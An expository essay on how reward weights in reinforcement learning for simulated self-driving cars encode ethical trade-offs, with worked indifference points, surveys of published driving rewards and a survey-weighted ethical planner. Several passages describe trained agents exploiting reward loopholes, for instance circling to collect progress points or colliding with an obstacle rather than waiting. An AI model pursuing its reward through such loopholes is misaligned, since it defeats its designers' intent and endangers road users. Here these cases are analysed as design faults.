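# Whether tuned reward weights can give a driving agent robust ethical priorities

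## What reward weights do, and what it means for a priority to be robust

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself to earn higher scores later. Engineers use it to train the part of a self-driving car that decides when to brake, turn or change lane, mostly in simulators, where a crash hurts nobody. A car should avoid hitting people, reach its destination, keep its passengers comfortable and obey traffic law, but these objectives often conflict. Engineers usually score each objective separately, multiply each score by a number called a reward weight, and add up the results. The weights, which are commonly picked by hand, help determine which objective gives way. Whether such weights can make a priority robust is partly a technical question and partly a question of who chose them and why.

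### One car and its reward

When a simulated car drives down a city street towards a speed bump, a rule called the *policy* picks its actions. The policy is usually a neural network, and training changes it gradually. At each step, often ten times a second, the policy receives a *state*, which includes the car's speed, its position in the lane, the distance to the bump and the positions of other road users. It then picks an *action*, such as pressing the brake. The simulator computes what happens next and returns a *reward*, which is a single number.

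The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole trip, and training pushes the policy towards a higher expected return. Most systems also apply a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a penalty ten seconds away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value, so the discount factor already acts as a weight on delayed harm. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) leaves discounting out of its comparison of published driving rewards, although nearly all the papers it examines used discounting to aid training.

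The reward at each step has to cover all the objectives at once. The standard way to do this is a weighted sum, also called linear scalarisation:

R = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + … + wₙ·rₙ

Each r is a reward component, which scores one objective at that step, and each w is its weight. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes this weighted sum as the typical form in current work. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the driving components into four groups: safety (a penalty for collisions or for getting too close), progress (distance covered, or speed), comfort (penalties for hard acceleration and for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes) and traffic rules (staying in lane, keeping to the speed limit). Most of the papers it reviews add the components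 without weights, which is the same as setting every weight to one, so the relative sizes of the components act as implicit weights.

Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, imagine a car approaching a speed bump with a passenger who has a bad back and gives speed a weight of 0.1, cost saving 0.5 and comfort 0.4. Braking scores −0.4, 0.4 and 2.1 on the three objectives, for a weighted sum of 1.0. Accelerating scores 5, −0.2 and −1, for a weighted sum of 0, so the car brakes. If the passenger had set the speed weight at 0.3 and left the others unchanged, accelerating would score 1.0 and braking 0.92, and the car would speed over the bump, a kind of reversal called a priority flip.

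Real rewards have more terms. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained one network that takes its reward settings as an input, and used it to produce three styles of simulated driver. These are the main settings:

| Setting | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Penalty for leaving the road | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
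| Discomfort penalty, per limit exceeded, per step | 0 | 0.015 | 0.0333 |
| Weight on lane alignment | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| Weight on keeping to the lane centre | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Speed above which a penalty starts (m/s) | 45 | 20 | 10 |
| Time to collision below which a penalty starts (s) | 1 | 3 | 8 |

In all three styles, reaching the goal earns 1, and every collision carries an extra penalty of a tenth of the car's speed in metres per second. The aggressive style crashed most often, as expected. The cautious style broke the comfort limits more often than the normal style did, even though it puts more than twice as much weight on comfort. Distelzweig and colleagues trace this to its low speed limit and long following gap, which keep forcing the car to adjust its speed. A weight on its own is thus a poor guide to behaviour, because the other reward terms also affect how the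 car brakes.

### Orders that a sum can and cannot hold

A priority order is a stated ranking of objectives, for example pedestrian safety before progress before comfort. A car that follows this order brakes for a child even if the sudden stop is uncomfortable for the passenger. A weighted sum can produce that behaviour, but it is *compensatory*, meaning that a large enough gain in a low-ranked objective always outweighs some loss in a high-ranked one.

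Under the normal style in the table, a collision at 10 m/s lowers the total reward by 5: a penalty of 4 plus the lost reward of 1 for arriving. Each step in which the car exceeds all three comfort limits (forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk) lowers it by 0.045. Counting only these terms, and without discounting, one extra percentage point of collision risk lowers the expected reward by 0.05, while two steps of harsh handling lower it by 0.09. A policy that maximises this reward will therefore accept the extra risk to avoid a fifth of a second of hard braking and swerving. A heavier collision penalty changes the exchange rate, meaning how much of one objective offsets a unit of another, but under any finite penalty the policy will still accept a small enough increase in collision risk for a smoother ride.

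Under a strict priority order, no gain on a lower objective makes up for any loss on a higher one. A car that puts pedestrian safety strictly first takes the slower street if that cuts the risk of hitting someone by even one in a billion, however long the detour. This is also called lexicographic order, after the dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

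The difference comes from the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. Under this axiom, given a bad, a middling and a good outcome, some gamble between the bad and the good is exactly as attractive as getting the middling one for certain. Suppose the outcomes are a crash, a parked car and a safe arrival. Every weighted sum that ranks them in that order has an indifference point, a crash probability at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked, whereas strict priority for avoiding crashes has none. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, build on an older result that preferences without this axiom need a list of numbers, compared entry by entry, instead of a single number. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) contains a matching proof for reinforcement learning that no single reward ranks policies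 the way a strict order over several rewards does, except in degenerate cases where only the top reward matters. Because the proof concerns the ranking of all policies, a heavy enough weight could still make the best policy respect the order in a particular simulator.

Abouelazm and colleagues point out that risk rises as soon as a car starts moving, so a car that gave collision risk strict priority would never pull away from the kerb. Designers can soften this by requiring only that a trajectory pass a safety check. *RefineDrive* (2026), a method for refining a driving model, gives a planned trajectory a bonus if it passes a hard safety check, and counts progress only for trajectories that pass. Every trajectory that passes outscores every one that fails. But this order holds between known trajectories. When the outcome is uncertain, a policy that maximises the expected value of such a score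 can still accept a small chance of failing the check in return for more progress.

The Pareto front is the set of policies that cannot be improved on one objective without doing worse on another. A car that could ride more smoothly at the same speed is not on it. Tuning the weights cannot produce every policy on the front. Suppose three policies on the front score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on speed and comfort. If the two weights add up to one, the compromise always has a weighted score of 4, while at least one of the extremes scores 5 or more. An engineer tuning towards the compromise would see the car jump from all speed to all comfort as the speed weight fell below one half. The compromise lies outside the convex hull, the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of weights. Deschamps and colleagues draw a policy of this kind in their own speed-and-comfort example.

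### Explicit numbers or a hidden order

The first argument for reward weights is that anyone can read, dispute and change them. A designer who trains a car to copy human drivers also makes trade-offs, but they aren't written down as numbers. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, trained a policy that accepts weights for aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency while the car is driving, so a passenger can change the driving style without retraining. As intended, more weight on speed raised the car's average velocity, and more weight on comfort reduced jerk. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue more broadly for keeping objectives separate and training a set of policies, so that the system can switch to another trade-off at once when the people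 concerned change, or change their minds. They also warn that a weighted sum, though simple, may not capture the behaviour its designers intended.

The adjustable weights in these systems mostly affect driving style. Surmann and colleagues put the penalties for collisions and for leaving the road in a fixed core reward that the passenger cannot change. *Distill to Think, Foresee to Act* (2026) also fixes the weights on collisions and on staying within the drivable area while the others vary. This is sensible engineering, but it leaves the values most directly tied to injury as the engineers set them. In Surmann and colleagues' core reward, a collision carries a base penalty of 5, and unnecessary idling carries a penalty of 3.5 at every step, with ten steps per second.

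Critics of weights object to how engineers choose numbers like those. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes the common workflow as a "semi-blind manual process" in which engineers combine everything into one reward, train the agent, look at its behaviour, and rework the reward if they dislike the result. The objection is that this lets engineers make a decision that belongs to other people, and makes the resulting behaviour hard to explain afterwards. Knox and colleagues provide some support for this objection. They calculated returns for nine published driving rewards, and seven gave a higher total to a trip that ends in a crash halfway than to a car that stays parked. Presumably none of the seven teams intended that ranking.

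Both sides can be right about the same car, because the weights are visible but the order of priorities has to be worked out from the weights, the sizes of the reward components and the length of the trip.

### Four tests of robustness

We can test a priority's robustness in four ways, and it may pass some tests and fail others. A priority that fails one is, to that extent, an artefact of tuning, meaning that the policy shows it only because of a particular weight setting or training run that nobody chose for ethical reasons.

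A robust priority order should survive small changes in the weights. In the speed-bump example, the speed weight can grow from 0.1 to about 0.285, a factor of nearly 2.9, before the car stops braking. That factor is the weight margin. There is no standard for how large it should be, but a reasonable minimum is that it covers all the values the designers would have considered equally good. If they would have accepted 2.5 as readily as 3.0, but the car yields to cyclists only at 3.0, the yielding is an artefact of which number they happened to choose.

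A test of whether priorities are robust has to include scenes that force a choice between two road users, because an average over many scenes can hold steady while the order of priorities flips in those few. Distelzweig and colleagues cut the normal style's collision penalty to a tenth, and the rate of at-fault collisions rose from 3.7% to 4.9%. Cutting the lane-alignment weight about fiftyfold had no clear effect on alignment. In *Driving is a Game* (2025), which describes a driving planner, different weight combinations made only a minor difference to performance, whereas removing whole terms hurt it. These results are all averages over many scenes, most of which may not force such a choice.

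**A new training run.** Training involves random choices fixed by a number called the seed, so the same reward can produce different policies under different seeds. Distelzweig and colleagues trained their simpler policy three times, and it scored 37 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 3, against replayed human traffic in difficult scenes. Surmann and colleagues used ten seeds and report a mean rate of collisions with other vehicles of 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.43, though that spread also includes differences between scenarios and passenger settings. Neither result shows whether the order of priorities changed from run to run. Under this test, a priority is an artefact if it appears in the policy the developers kept but is missing from others they trained on the same reward with different seeds.

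Distelzweig and colleagues trained policies by self-play, with copies of one policy driving every car. The policy trained on a simple reward hardly ever caused a collision when it drove among its own copies. Its collision rate was about ten times as high when the other cars followed a standard rule-based model, and 100 billion steps of training did not close the gap. The gap was even wider with a second reward, which had a collision penalty six times as heavy and extra terms for comfort and lane-keeping.

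If the car collides more often among unfamiliar drivers, it may have misjudged them rather than changed the order of its priorities. To distinguish these explanations, a tester needs scenes in which the car could have protected either objective. If the order in those scenes holds only in the traffic the policy trained with, it is an artefact of that traffic. Results involving pedestrians deserve particular suspicion because pedestrians and cyclists in this simulator replay recorded movements and never react to the car.

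A priority can pass every technical test even if nobody has a reason for choosing its weights over others. All eight author teams who told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. Weights found this way may suit only the algorithm and length of training used to tune them, and they reflect whatever the engineer happened to be watching.

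Fitting the weights to data does not settle which weights to use either. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports weights learned for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and scores how well each reward's ranking of trajectories agrees with given preferences. The weight on a safe landing was three times as large as the weight on a crash with one seed, which scored 0.88, but slightly smaller than the crash weight with another, which scored 0.84. If such different weights can fit the data similarly well, choosing between them requires some other justification.

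A car's reward weights also have to be justifiable to people outside the engineering team. Knox and colleagues count passengers, manufacturers, regulators, and nearby pedestrians and residents among those with a stake in the reward, and expect the proper balance between them to vary by region. A weight fails this test if the only reason engineers can give a pedestrian for it is that training worked better that way.

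## Reading the value judgements in a set of weights

A pedestrian cannot agree or disagree with a collision weight of 15, because the number means nothing until someone works out what it trades for what. To do that, choose some outcomes that people care about, such as arriving, staying parked and hitting a cyclist. Then add up everything the reward function gives for each one over a whole trip, and compare the totals. The differences between the totals are exchange rates: hitting a cyclist might cost as much as so many seconds of delay. The totals also give an indifference point. Write A for the total for arriving, C for crashing, and S for a safe alternative such as not setting off. A trip with crash probability p is worth (1 − p)·A + p·C on average, which equals S when

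p = (A − S) / (A − C)

A policy that maximises expected reward sets off only when the crash risk is below this value.

### The price of hitting a cyclist

In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a simulated car on recorded traffic. Their reward gives 25 points for arriving and subtracts 15 for hitting a vulnerable road user, 15 for leaving the road and 10 for hitting another vehicle.

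The safe alternative, standing still, earns 0 from the speed and progress terms. Setting off has a positive expected value when 25(1 − p) − 15p is above 0, which is true when p is below 0.625. On these terminal rewards alone, the best policy would therefore start a trip that had a 62% chance of hitting a cyclist. For a collision with another vehicle, the limit is 25/35, or about 71%.

The same four weights also determine how the agent trades off harm to different road users. Hitting a cyclist and running off the road both carry a penalty of 15, so the reward gives a policy that must do one or the other no reason to choose the verge. Suppose the car can either hit another vehicle for certain or swerve, with probability q of hitting a cyclist and otherwise a clear run to the destination. Swerving has the higher expected reward until q reaches 0.875, where 25(1 − q) − 15q = −10. The penalty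 for hitting a person is 50% larger than the penalty for hitting a vehicle, but the 25 points for arriving outweigh this apparent priority for people.

These sums leave out the per-step rewards, and including them makes the weights look worse. Driving at the desired speed earns 0.7 per step from the speed term, so at ten steps a second the car recovers the 15-point penalty in just over two seconds. Li and Okhrin also train their agent under a separate limit on risk, so 0.625 describes the terminal rewards, not how the trained car drives.

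The indifference point also depends on the safe alternative. If the car could wait for the cyclist to pass and still collect its 25 points, then S = 25, the indifference point is zero, and no risk is worth taking. An indifference point therefore needs to be stated with its alternative, as in "up to 62% rather than not going at all".

To lower the limit from 62.5% to 1% when the alternative is not going, an engineer would have to raise the penalty from 15 to 2,475. A limit of one in a million needs a penalty of about 25 million. Training software can shrink penalties that large. In the course slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox warns about clipping, which cuts off rewards beyond a fixed range. If an algorithm clips every reward to between −1 and 1, rewards of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving become −1 and +1, and the limit becomes 50%.

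### Why the weights themselves mislead

Comparing the weights without working out totals gives wrong answers for several reasons. The simplest is that a weight's effect depends on the units of the quantity it multiplies, which can't be read from the weight alone. Knox and colleagues list the reward that came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, in 2017. It gives 1 point per metre of progress, takes away 2 points for a car fully on the pavement, and multiplies collision damage by −0.00002. They record damage as running from 0 to 1, so wrecking the car reduces the reward by as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. If the simulator had reported damage on a scale up to a million, the same weight would have made a wreck equivalent to losing 20 metres.

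How often a component applies matters just as much. CIRL, a driving system that Liang and colleagues published in 2018, deducts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian and 100 for overlapping the pavement. It applies the collision penalty once but the pavement penalty at every step, ten times a second. A car with a wheel on the kerb for one second therefore loses ten times as many points as one that hits a pedestrian. CIRL also adds the car's speed in kilometres per hour to the reward at each step, so at 60 km/h the car gains 120 points in two steps, more than the collision penalty.

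A crash also ends the trip, so the car stops collecting reward. Knox and colleagues estimate that under CIRL's reward a successful one-kilometre drive scores 36,000 points and a drive that crashes halfway scores 16,900. Of the 19,100-point difference, 18,000 is speed reward for the half that the car never drove, 1,000 comes from an assumed second in the wrong lane, and only 100 is the collision penalty. Nearly all of the deterrent is therefore lost speed reward, which shrinks as the car nears its destination. With one second left to drive, it is 600 points. The reward therefore gives the car less reason to avoid hitting a pedestrian at the end of the trip than at the beginning, although no designer specified this.

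Time limits work in a similar way. In 2018, Isele and colleagues trained a car to cross an intersection with a reward of +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2-second step. On Knox and colleagues' estimates, a successful crossing scores 0.8, a crash −10.1, and standing still until the 20-second limit −1. The indifference point is therefore a crash risk of 1.8/10.9, or 16.5%. For crossings with a blocked view, Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds. Standing still until that limit scores −3, and if the other two totals stay the same, the indifference point rises to 35%. The longer limit more than doubles the risk worth taking because a car that never crosses loses points for longer.

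In the slides, Knox gives a rule for these cases. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is best. Adding the same number to every step is harmless only if all trips last equally long, and car trips don't. Subtracting a little at each step to hurry the car along also makes every early ending more attractive, including a crash.

The discount factor, γ, sets how much a future reward counts relative to an immediate one. With steps of a tenth of a second, a reward falls to a tenth of its value after 2.2 seconds at γ = 0.9, after 23 seconds at 0.99 and after nearly four minutes at 0.999. The discount applies per step, so the length of a step also matters. Chen and colleagues' 2019 reward, also in Knox and colleagues' collection, applies 0.99 every 0.4 seconds, which increases the 23 seconds to about 92.

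Knox distinguishes two uses of the discount factor that papers often confuse. One is part of the task definition and determines which policies count as better. The other is a setting of the learning algorithm, which engineers lower to keep training stable. For tasks that end, such as a car trip, Knox's slides recommend no discounting in the task definition, partly because people don't discount outcomes exponentially and partly because undiscounted totals are easier to interpret. The algorithm still trains the policy with its own discount factor, so someone interpreting the weights should calculate the totals both with that factor and without discounting.

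### A blocked road

Suppose a fallen tree blocks the only lane. The reward takes away 0.1 for every step the car waits and 50 for a collision, which ends the trip. Waiting indefinitely costs 0.1 + 0.1·γ + 0.1·γ² and so on, which adds up to

0.1 / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, the total penalty for waiting is 10. The penalty for a collision is 50, so the car waits. At γ = 0.999, the total for waiting rises to 100, and driving into the tree becomes the better choice, although the weights and the road are the same. The preferred choice changes at γ = 0.998, where the two penalties are equal.

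At a discount factor of 0.999, ramming the tree can score better than waiting even if the car expects the tree to be removed eventually. The car loses 50 points by waiting about 693 steps, or 69 seconds, ignoring anything it would earn after the road cleared. Without discounting, it loses that much in 500 steps. An engineer might reasonably want the car to plan further ahead, but raising the discount factor to achieve this could turn a car that waits into one that rams obstacles.

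*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) uses a blocked road to motivate its reward design, and credits the case to Knox and colleagues. A human driver would wait for as long as the obstacle stayed, they write, while a trained agent can choose to collide because the penalties for lost progress add up. They add that changing the weights may help but does not fully solve the problem, and the arithmetic supports this. A collision penalty of 101 would keep the car waiting at γ = 0.999 but not at 0.9999, where the discounted penalty for waiting totals 1,000. With no discounting and no time limit, no finite collision penalty is enough.

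Abouelazm and colleagues see a deeper fault in the usual safety term, which penalises the car only when it crashes. They add a penalty that grows as the car gets dangerously close to something, scale each driving objective to a common range, and weight the lower levels of their hierarchy by powers of 0.25. When a trip runs out of time, they end it without a penalty so that the car does not learn to avoid long waits.

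Their parameters still penalise waiting, though. One term penalises any departure from a desired speed of 4 m/s, and at a standstill the weighted penalty is 0.125 points per step. The penalty for a collision ranges from 25 points at very low speed to 50 at full speed. Before discounting, 200 steps of standing still therefore add up to the same penalty as a very slow collision. At γ = 0.99 the total penalty for waiting never exceeds 12.5, so the car has no incentive to crash just to avoid waiting. At γ = 0.999 the total could reach 125 if the time limit allowed.

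The tests also show a trade-off that could not have been predicted from the terminal weights. Abouelazm and colleagues trained agents with and without the risk term and ran them through simulated intersections with vehicles and fixed obstacles. In the lightest traffic, the term cut the share of trips ending in a collision from 35.5% to 19.6%, but the share ending off the road rose from 0.2% to 7.3%. In the heaviest traffic, the off-road share rose from zero to 12.8%. They call the rise in heavy traffic a necessary trade-off, but their own terminal rewards give leaving the road a penalty of 50, at least as large as the penalty for any collision. This shift in behaviour is a good reason to treat the sums in this section as describing the reward and to test the trained policy separately.

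### Eight checks on published rewards

Knox and colleagues turned this kind of reading into eight checks and applied them to rewards from 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They reconstructed the full task for ten of the papers, usually by writing to the researchers. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

| Check | What goes wrong | What they found |
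|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, such as keeping to the lane centre, instead of for results | 13 of 19 papers |
| Wrong order | A trip that everyone thinks worse scores higher | 7 of the 9 rewards that allowed the sum |
| Wrong risk tolerance | The indifference point allows far more crashes than people would | The other 2 of the 9 |
| Loopholes | The agent earns more by behaving badly, for example by circling to collect progress points | No disasters; one car stuck to the track centre at the expense of its racing line |
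| Missing objectives | The reward ignores something that matters, such as the passengers' experience | No count |
| Double counting | Two components penalise the same harm, such as collisions and repair bills | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward until training works | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out the discount, step length or ending rules | 9 of 10 papers |

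Shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide learning, makes it harder to read values from weights. A penalty for changing lanes may look like a judgement that lane changes are bad, when the designer only wanted steadier driving early in training. Whatever the designer intended, the penalty will still make the car hesitate to change lanes to get away from an erratic pedestrian. Knox and colleagues recommend writing the true reward and the shaping reward as separate functions and reporting both totals. None of the eight shaped rewards they studied closely was written and reported this way.

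The check on risk tolerance can find flaws in rewards that rank outcomes correctly. In an example from Knox's slides, arriving scores 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. With these scores, a trip with a one-in-ten chance of a crash averages 4, which is higher than the score for staying parked.

To compare such limits with human driving, Knox and colleagues convert them into kilometres per collision. The most cautious reward they found comes from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds. It subtracts 0.1 for each step, 0.1 for each acceleration, and 500 plus 1,000 times the squared speed for a collision. On a 40-metre route, success scores −31, standing still until the time limit −120, and crashing halfway about −2,342. (The paper prints −515.71 for the crash, which leaves out the squared-speed term, but its final result matches the full formula.) Driving and standing still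 have equal expected scores when the crash risk is 3.8%. At that risk, the car completes about 25 trips for each crash, or 1.02 km per collision. Isele and colleagues' intersection reward with the 20-second limit gives 0.11 km per collision.

Knox and colleagues compare these figures with estimates for American drivers. Even under the LeTS-Drive reward, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would count as acceptable. The comparison is rough, since 40 metres through a crowd is harder to drive than 40 metres of average road, and several of the route lengths are guesses. But these errors would have to be enormous to change the conclusion for any of the nine rewards. One of the nine was written for a racing game, where tolerating crashes is more excusable.

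Designers have a practical reason for light collision penalties. A car that has just begun to learn crashes constantly, and if each crash carries a heavy penalty, it learns never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that engineers should solve it in training. They can begin with a policy that already drives tolerably, or start the collision weight low and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. In either case, the final weight should reflect the risk that people would accept on a real road.

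Knox and colleagues also suggest scoring everything in money, so that the components need no weights. Some prices already exist. The US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, based on what people will pay for small reductions in the risk of death. Converting a reward into money is a good test even if the reward wasn't designed that way. If arriving is worth $25 to a passenger, Li and Okhrin's terminal rewards imply a penalty of $15 for hitting a cyclist. If one struck cyclist in twenty dies, the deaths alone would justify a penalty of $580,000, and the indifference point would drop from 62.5% to about one in 23,000. Other objectives are harder to price. Breaking traffic law can lead to a fine, an afternoon in court or a prison term, and Knox and colleagues see no obvious way to convert one into another.

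The first version of this work appeared in 2021, and Knox and colleagues published the final one in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. The nine rewards date from 2017 to 2020, so the failure counts are weak evidence of what engineers write today. Knox and colleagues could find no research on how to measure how well a reward matches the interests of the people affected. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) has since supplied such a measure, which compares a person's ranking of trajectories, including gambles between them, with the ranking that the reward produces. The paper warns that the score will be misleading if the person states preferences they don't hold.

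Practice seems to have changed less. Abouelazm and colleagues still complained in 2025 that researchers neglect reward design in favour of learning algorithms. The 2026 simulator reward of Distelzweig and colleagues at least scores a crash lower than staying parked. But it favours driving over staying parked until the crash risk reaches 20% per trip in the normal driving style and 43% in the aggressive one. These figures assume that staying parked scores 0, and they count only the terms for arriving and for a collision at 10 m/s.

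### Weights that suit one algorithm

Reading a weight as a value judgement assumes that somebody made that judgement. Engineers who reached the number by trial and error may have chosen it only because it helped one algorithm to learn. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examines the extent of this problem. It first reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

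Booth and colleagues ran their experiments in a small grid game called Hungry Thirsty. Food lies in one corner and water in another, and the agent's task is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without being hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function in this game is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, which leaves little room for elaborate designs. The real goal is known exactly, so the researchers could check every reward function against it.

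They trained agents on 5,196 such rewards, ten times each, using a simple algorithm called Q-learning, and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the real task. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, which sets how strongly each new experience alters the agent, and ranked the rewards again. The rankings were almost unrelated, with agreement between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. With one reward, agents did about seven and a half times as well at a discount factor of 0.8 as at 0.99.

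With 107 rewards and four algorithms, agreement between the rankings of the rewards under different algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. In the first set of runs, one reward scored 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C, which had learned almost nothing, although both are designed to maximise the same total. The scores add up performance over the whole of training, so a reward that leads to good behaviour slowly also ranks low. Some of the disagreement is therefore about speed of learning more than final behaviour.

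Booth and colleagues then gave the game to 30 people at four American research universities, mostly doctoral students, who had experience with reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a bonus for the best agents. They tried an average of 4.1 rewards each. Almost all participants added guidance for the agent, although every available algorithm could learn from the goal alone.

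Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning they had discarded an earlier reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant gave up a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031. The test makes it easy to count as overfitting, because a clear win by any of several earlier rewards under any of the three algorithms is enough.

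Booth and colleagues also calculated the best possible policy for each submitted reward, which doesn't depend on luck in training. For 53% of participants, that policy failed at the task when food and water were in opposite corners. These participants had written down the wrong goal, even though the game's reward had only four numbers.

Their spoken comments suggest why. About 83% chose the numbers by ranking how good each condition was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. This is a reasonable ranking of how pleasant the conditions are, but when used as a reward it gives the agent 0.3 a step for standing at the water and drinking for ever.

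Designers of driving rewards can easily make the same mistake, because it sounds like a cautious answer to an ethical question. A designer might ask whether a collision is 500 times as bad as a tenth of a second of delay, decide that it is at least that bad, and choose the weights in the blocked-road example. Those weights fail because delays last much longer than a tenth of a second, and the penalties add up.

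A toy game can't show how often this happens with cars, and Booth and colleagues list their reliance on a single task as a limitation. Designers still tune rewards through repeated revision, which is the subject of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026). When judging a set of weights, it helps to ask the engineers which weights they changed because of what they wanted the car to achieve, and which they changed because training had stalled. Knox and colleagues regard the first kind of change as legitimate but accept the second only in a separate shaping reward.

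### Exchange rates inside a benchmark score

Scores that rank finished driving systems also contain weights, but people who would always check a reward function before accepting it often accept a score without checking it. Some scores hide their weights by leaving things out. California requires companies to report how often a safety driver takes over or the automated mode switches off. Other people use the state's accident reports to calculate miles per collision, which gives a scraped bumper the same weight as a pedestrian's death.

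The CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark built on the simulator, does vary its collision penalty by what the agent hits. Under version 2.0 of its rules, the score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.65 for hitting a fixed object.

The order looks right, with people first and objects last. But a car that finishes the route and hits one pedestrian scores 50, the same as a car that harms nobody and stops halfway. A car that finishes after hitting two lampposts scores 42, so on this scale hitting two lampposts is worse than hitting one pedestrian. A car that finishes after damaging two vehicles scores even lower, at 36.

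A cautious car that completes 95% of a route without incident scores 95. A bolder car that always finishes but hits one pedestrian with probability p averages 100 − 50p, so it ranks higher whenever p is below 10%. The weights therefore make 5% of a route worth a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian. The limit is 12.5% for hitting a vehicle and about 14% for hitting a fixed object.

Because the factors multiply, the penalty for a collision also shrinks as a drive gets worse. On a completed route, a car loses 50 points for hitting the first pedestrian, 25 for the second and 12.5 for the third. A car that covers only 40% of its route loses 20 points for the first. A weighted sum at least deducts the same number of points for each pedestrian hit.

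Measuring progress by the share of the route completed also involves a judgement about passengers. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops exactly halfway with one that completes half its trips and declines the others before setting off. Both cars average 50% progress, but the researchers would much prefer the second for their own commutes, because a declined trip would leave them at home rather than at the side of a road.

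These factors enter training only if a team uses the score as its reward. They still affect which policy ends up in the car, because a team that trains ten policies and keeps the one with the highest score has selected it by the benchmark's trade-offs, whatever weights the team wrote into its own reward.

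## Taking the weights from people's moral judgements

Engineers who don't want to choose the weights themselves can ask other people for moral judgements and calculate the weights from the answers. This addresses the complaint that nobody outside the engineering team had a say. But the engineers still have a good deal of influence, because they decide which trade-offs to ask about and how to combine hundreds of different answers into one set of weights.

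At the Technical University of Munich, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, described a driving program that divides risk among road users according to several ethical principles. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, then used a survey to set the weights on three of those principles and tested the result in simulation.

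### A planner that divides up risk

The Munich program is a planner with a cost function, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Ten times a second it generates many possible trajectories for the next two seconds, calculates a cost for each, and follows the one with the lowest cost. It considers trajectories above a fixed risk limit only if it finds no others. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, but the program's method of choosing between trajectories is not learned.

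The weights therefore apply directly to each decision, with no discount factor or training run in between. An engineer could not simply copy them into a reward function, because its terms would add up over every step of a trip.

For every trajectory and every road user, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm it would do:

R = p · H

Geisslinger scores harm from 0 to 1 as the estimated probability of a serious injury, using a curve fitted to American crash records. The inputs are the two parties' speeds and masses, the angle of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. The estimate excludes property damage, age and gender.

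Three principles then turn these risks into costs. The *Bayes principle* aims for the lowest average risk across all n road users:

B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

The *equality principle* aims for the smallest average gap between the risks of any two road users:

E = (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs) / (number of pairs)

The *maximin principle*, which goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, looks only at the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is:

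M = (largest H)ᵍ, with g at least 1

The exponent g scales M down. Without it, M would usually be much larger than B and E, because they contain small collision probabilities and M does not. The risk cost of a trajectory is the weighted sum w_B·B + w_E·E + w_M·M, with weights that add up to one.

Geisslinger combines the principles because each can give an absurd answer when used alone. A car following only the equality principle would choose certain, gravest harm to two people over leaving one safe and the other with a 10% chance of a slight injury. A car following only the Bayes principle would choose a 50% chance of the gravest harm to one person over a 50% chance for each of two people of a harm of 0.6, on a scale where the gravest harm is 1.

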